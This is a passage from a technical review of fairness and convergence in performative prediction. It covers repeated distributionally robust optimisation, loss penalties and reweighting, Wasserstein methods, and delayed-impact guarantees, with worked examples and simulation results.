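The chain concerns group shares and does not guarantee that the model stabilises. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) repeatedly apply DRO to the population that the previous model produced, and study when this process converges to a stable model.

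Ordinary retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε measures how strongly people respond to the model. The condition for repeated DRO is that

ω × ε × β/γ < 1.

Here β and γ describe the smoothness and curvature of the worst-case loss instead of the ordinary loss. The new factor, ω, measures how far the worst-case distribution moves when the actual distribution moves. If the left side is 0.5, the distance to the stable model at least halves each round.

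Peet-Pare and colleagues tested convergence on credit records by simulating borrowers who change some of their features to get a better score. Repeated DRO converged when ε was 0.01 or 1. When ε was 10, repeated DRO and average-loss training both ended up moving within a small region. Neither converged when ε was 100.

The second dataset was synthetic because the credit records had no demographic data. It had 80% of people in group A and 20% in group B, and no single straight boundary could classify both groups well. These are the accuracies after 30 rounds with the weakest response, ε = 0.01.

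| Training method | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.3% | 54.0% | 83.4% |
| Repeated DRO | 68.7% | 67.0% | 68.4% |

Per 100 people, repeated DRO correctly classified about three more members of group B and about 16 fewer members of group A than average-loss training did. When people responded more strongly (ε = 0.5), repeated DRO reduced overall accuracy by less, from 83.8% with average-loss training to 72.5%, and raised group B's accuracy from 54.0% to 66.0%.

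No group lost members in this experiment, so it does not test whether serving a group better keeps its members. The theorem also does not guarantee equal losses at the stable model. Peet-Pare and colleagues expect a fair result because DRO tends to even out losses.

### Why fairness methods can prevent convergence

Jin and colleagues argue that standard DRO and common fairness penalties can stop retraining from converging. In their DRO example, a model makes a single prediction θ, with squared loss, for two groups whose outcomes are +1 and −1. People respond immediately to the prediction, and the +1 group makes up (1 + θ)/2 of the population.

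1. At the start, the group at +1 has a 40% share and the higher loss. The adversary raises its weight to 60%, the most that the uncertainty set allows.
2. The best prediction for those weights is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Deploying it raises the group's actual share to 60%.
3. The group at −1 now has the higher loss, so the adversary raises its weight to 60%, and the best prediction is −0.2.
4. Deploying that model returns the shares to 40% and 60%, and the cycle repeats forever.

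The calculation is right, but the procedure is not quite DRO. The developer fits each model to the weights that were worst for the previous model, whereas DRO chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss. That model is θ = 0, because both groups then have a loss of 1, and any other prediction lets the adversary raise the loss above 1. Exact DRO would therefore deploy 0 in the first round, the shares would become equal, and the model would not change after that. The example is still a useful warning, because many practical algorithms alternate between updating the weights and updating the model. It resembles the earlier game in which an adversary with too large a step size made the model jump back and forth.

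The example for penalties adds ρ times the variance of the group losses to the average loss, where ρ sets the penalty's strength. One group has x = 1 and y = −1, the other has x = 2 and y = 1, and the model predicts θx. With ρ = 0.6, the penalised loss is no longer convex, because its curvature at θ = 1 is −0.4. Jin and colleagues take convexity to be necessary for convergence, so they conclude that retraining fails to converge.

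The cited theorem guarantees convergence for convex losses but leaves other cases open, so losing convexity does not imply that retraining fails to converge. If the data stay fixed as the example describes, the penalised loss has a single minimum, near θ = 0.07, and retraining finds the same model every time.

### Gentler penalties

Jin and colleagues propose three alternatives, each of which increases the influence of high losses gradually. In all three, ρ controls the strength.

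- The group penalty adds ρ times the average of the squared group losses, weighted by share.
- The individual penalty adds ρ times the average squared loss over all examples, so it needs no group labels.
- Reweighting gives each group a weight proportional to its share × (1 + ρ × its loss in the previous round).

Reweighting stops the oscillation in the DRO example. The group at +1 starts with a share of 0.4 and a loss of 1.44, and the other group starts with a share of 0.6 and a loss of 0.64. With ρ = 1, each group's weight is proportional to its share times one plus its loss, which gives 0.4 × 2.44 = 0.976 and 0.6 × 1.64 = 0.984. These weights are almost equal, so the next prediction is −0.004 and the shares become almost equal too.

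The individual penalty turns out to be a version of chi-squared DRO. For any loss ℓ,

ℓ + ρℓ² = ρ × (ℓ + 1/(2ρ))² − 1/(4ρ).

Minimising the average of the left side is therefore the same as minimising the average of (ℓ − η)² with a threshold η of −1/(2ρ). Hashimoto and colleagues minimise the same quantity, except that they choose the threshold and ignore losses below it. With a negative threshold, no example has zero weight and weights change slowly as losses change, but the certificate is weaker. If everyone has a loss of 1 and ρ is 1, the bound on the loss of a group with a 20% share is −0.5 + √5 × 1.5, or about 2.85.

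Jin and colleagues prove that retraining with their methods converges if

ε × (1 + β′/γ) < 1.

Here ε also limits how much of the difference between two populations can remain after a round under the same model. For the two penalties, β′ is β multiplied by 1 + 2ρ × the highest possible loss. For reweighting, the factor is 1 + ρ × the highest possible loss. Since β is never less than γ, ε must be below one half even without a penalty. If β equals γ and both the highest loss and ρ are 1, ε must be below one quarter for the penalties and one third for reweighting. A stronger fairness method therefore converges reliably only when the population responds less to the model.

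A service that keeps most of its users will usually fail this test, because most of any imbalance carries over to the next round. The theorem doesn't cover even the example that Jin and colleagues use to show how a group disappears. In that example, average-loss training raises the majority's share from 70% to 74% in the first round, while training with the group penalty and ρ = 1 raises it to about 72.5%. However large ρ is, training with the penalty still slightly favours the larger group, so the smaller group still disappears, but more slowly. Exact min-max training would predict 0.5, halfway between the groups, which gives both the same loss and keeps the shares at 70% and 30%.

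When retraining converges, a larger ρ can produce a fairer result. Jin and colleagues prove that, with the group penalty and two groups whose shares depend on loss, raising ρ never widens the gap between the groups' losses at the stable model. They assume that the majority always has the lower loss and that a wider gap in losses leads to a wider gap in shares.

Their simulations agree. In one, on 10,000 artificial examples, average-loss training gave the widest gaps. Only about half of a group's share carried over from one round to the next in that simulation, and no group's share could fall below 2%, so it was an easier test than a service with loyal users and no minimum share. With a small neural network on images of digits, the methods still reduced the gap, but two were unstable at the highest setting.

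### How both results can be true

Repeated DRO can converge under the conditions that Peet-Pare and colleagues state, but a reweighting procedure can oscillate when those conditions don't hold. In the oscillating example, ε is 1 and β equals γ, so the example doesn't meet the convergence condition even for ordinary retraining. It also doesn't meet the stricter condition that Jin and colleagues use, although they present it as evidence that DRO can fail under milder assumptions.

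The condition for repeated DRO can fail at a more basic level, because min-max training often ends where two groups have equal losses, and the worst-case distribution can change abruptly there. In the same example, moving θ from just below 0 to just above it hardly changes the actual shares, but it changes the worst-case share of the group at +1 from about 69% to about 31%. No finite ω can account for such a jump. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the assumptions about the worst case "unrealistic" in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*. But the condition is sufficient for convergence, not necessary, and exact DRO converges immediately in this example without satisfying it.

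Jia and colleagues prove convergence differently, using the equivalence mentioned earlier between the worst case over a Wasserstein ball and a penalty on parameter size. If this penalty has curvature ρ, retraining converges when εβ/(γ + ρ) is below 1. With ε = 0.6, β = 2 and γ = 1, the ratio for average-loss training is 1.2, which is above this limit. A penalty with ρ = 1 reduces the ratio to 0.6, so robust training can help retraining converge.

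However, such a penalty gives no extra weight to badly served people. In simulations on credit records with 200 training examples, the robust model did better on new data when people responded strongly, but the test did not compare groups.

*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) lets the size of the uncertainty set depend on the deployed model, and proves convergence even for an algorithm that takes only one small training step per round. If the developer finds the worst case only approximately, the model ends up only near the stable point. For losses that are not concave in the data, the proof requires a large enough penalty for moving the data, which shrinks the uncertainty set. The set may then be too small to contain the minority's distribution.

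### When the developer is wrong about how people respond

Finding the performatively optimal model is harder than finding a stable one because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the developer has to compare what would happen under every available model. In practice, the developer has to predict how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed, and the prediction may be wrong.

*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) applies DRO to this problem. The developer states how they expect the population to respond to each model, then allows the true response to differ by up to a chosen amount. The method picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss over the allowed responses. That worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true average loss after deployment if the true response is among those allowed, but otherwise the true loss can exceed it.

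The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between two populations as the average logarithm of their density ratio. A group with share α has a density ratio of at most 1/α relative to the whole population, so its divergence is at most ln(1/α). The radius is the largest divergence that training allows for. A radius of about 1.6 therefore covers every group with a share of at least 20%, and a radius of 3.0 covers groups of at least 5%. A group stays protected after people respond only if its share is still that large in the population that the new model produces. The developer must also have predicted that population correctly, or chosen a larger radius to allow for mistakes.

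In training, the method gives each example a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. When the strength of this weighting is set to 1, an example with a loss of 3 has about 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 1.

Xue and Sun tested the method on credit records with simulated borrowers whose responsiveness the developer had misjudged. The robust model had a better worst case than the ordinary one when the possible error was moderate or large, but the ordinary model was better when there was no error. In a second test, with artificial majority and minority groups, increasing the strength narrowed the gap between the groups but raised the average loss. Training used no group labels, but the researchers used a small labelled sample to choose the strength, aiming to keep the minority's loss at most 25% above the majority's.

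### Guarantees about what happens to people later

Low loss does not ensure that people are better off. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, therefore put a limit directly on a later outcome, such as a person's savings rate two years after a loan decision. The developer chooses a minimum average outcome for each known group, for example the group's average under the current model. Their algorithm, ELF, returns a new model that falls short of this minimum with a probability of at most δ, which the developer also chooses. It has four steps:

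1. Collect records of past decisions, with the probability that the old model gave to each decision and the person's later outcome.
2. Use part of the records to train a new model.
3. On the remaining records, weight each outcome by the new model's probability of that decision divided by the old model's. If the old model gave someone a 20% chance of a loan and the new one gives 60%, the outcome of that loan counts three times.
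4. Calculate a lower confidence limit on each group's average outcome. Return the model if every limit is high enough, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

ELF does not require a model of how a decision affects people, unlike the lending simulations, which assume that repaying or defaulting changes a borrower's score by a fixed number of points. But it needs enough records from each group. With 200 records, outcomes between 0 and 1, weights of up to 3 and δ = 10%, the more conservative of its two formulas subtracts 0.23 from the estimated average, so a small group's outcomes would have to improve a great deal to pass ELF's test. The other formula usually subtracts less but assumes the average is roughly normally distributed.

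Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in American foster care, using a model that predicted whether they would find full-time work. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that violated the limits for Black or White people. The standard fairness methods and ordinary training always produced models that violated at least one of these limits. With 1,000 examples, ELF's accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the others, and the gap narrowed with more data. With 4,096 examples, ELF returned a model 91% of the time.

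The later outcomes were artificial, though. In the main experiment, they depended mostly on whether the model made a positive prediction, so a model could improve them by making more such predictions. Only ELF used data on these outcomes, so its advantage is unsurprising. The experiment confirms that the guarantee works when its assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that the world has not changed since the developer collected the records. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic when an outcome takes years to measure. The assumption is especially doubtful in a feedback loop, because each new model can change who applies. Returning "No Solution Found" also counts as fair by definition. If the developer then keeps using the old model, any group that model is driving away will keep shrinking.

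The old model must also have had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a similar assumption for settings such as lending, where no outcome is observed for refused applicants. Anyone the lender might refuse must previously have had some chance of approval, so the lender sometimes has to approve people it is unsure about. When these chances are very small, the weights become very large and the estimates unstable. The method reduces this problem by combining the probabilities from all earlier policies. The paper also assumes that each group's behaviour follows the same pattern over time, and suggests retraining when the pattern changes.

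### Tests with real users

A developer who wants to keep users can also train for retention directly. In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, retention-based dating rankings kept more users than a fairness method did, even at the best setting of that method's fairness weight, and they still kept the most users when people's popularity changed. But these results are for all users together, and a service can raise overall retention while losing a minority, as the symmetric example showed.

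The experiments on repeated DRO, the gentler penalties, the Wasserstein methods and the delayed-impact guarantee all simulate people's responses or later outcomes. This includes the 2026 credit-scoring test by Wang and colleagues. The autocomplete study collected responses from real people but simulated the later rounds.
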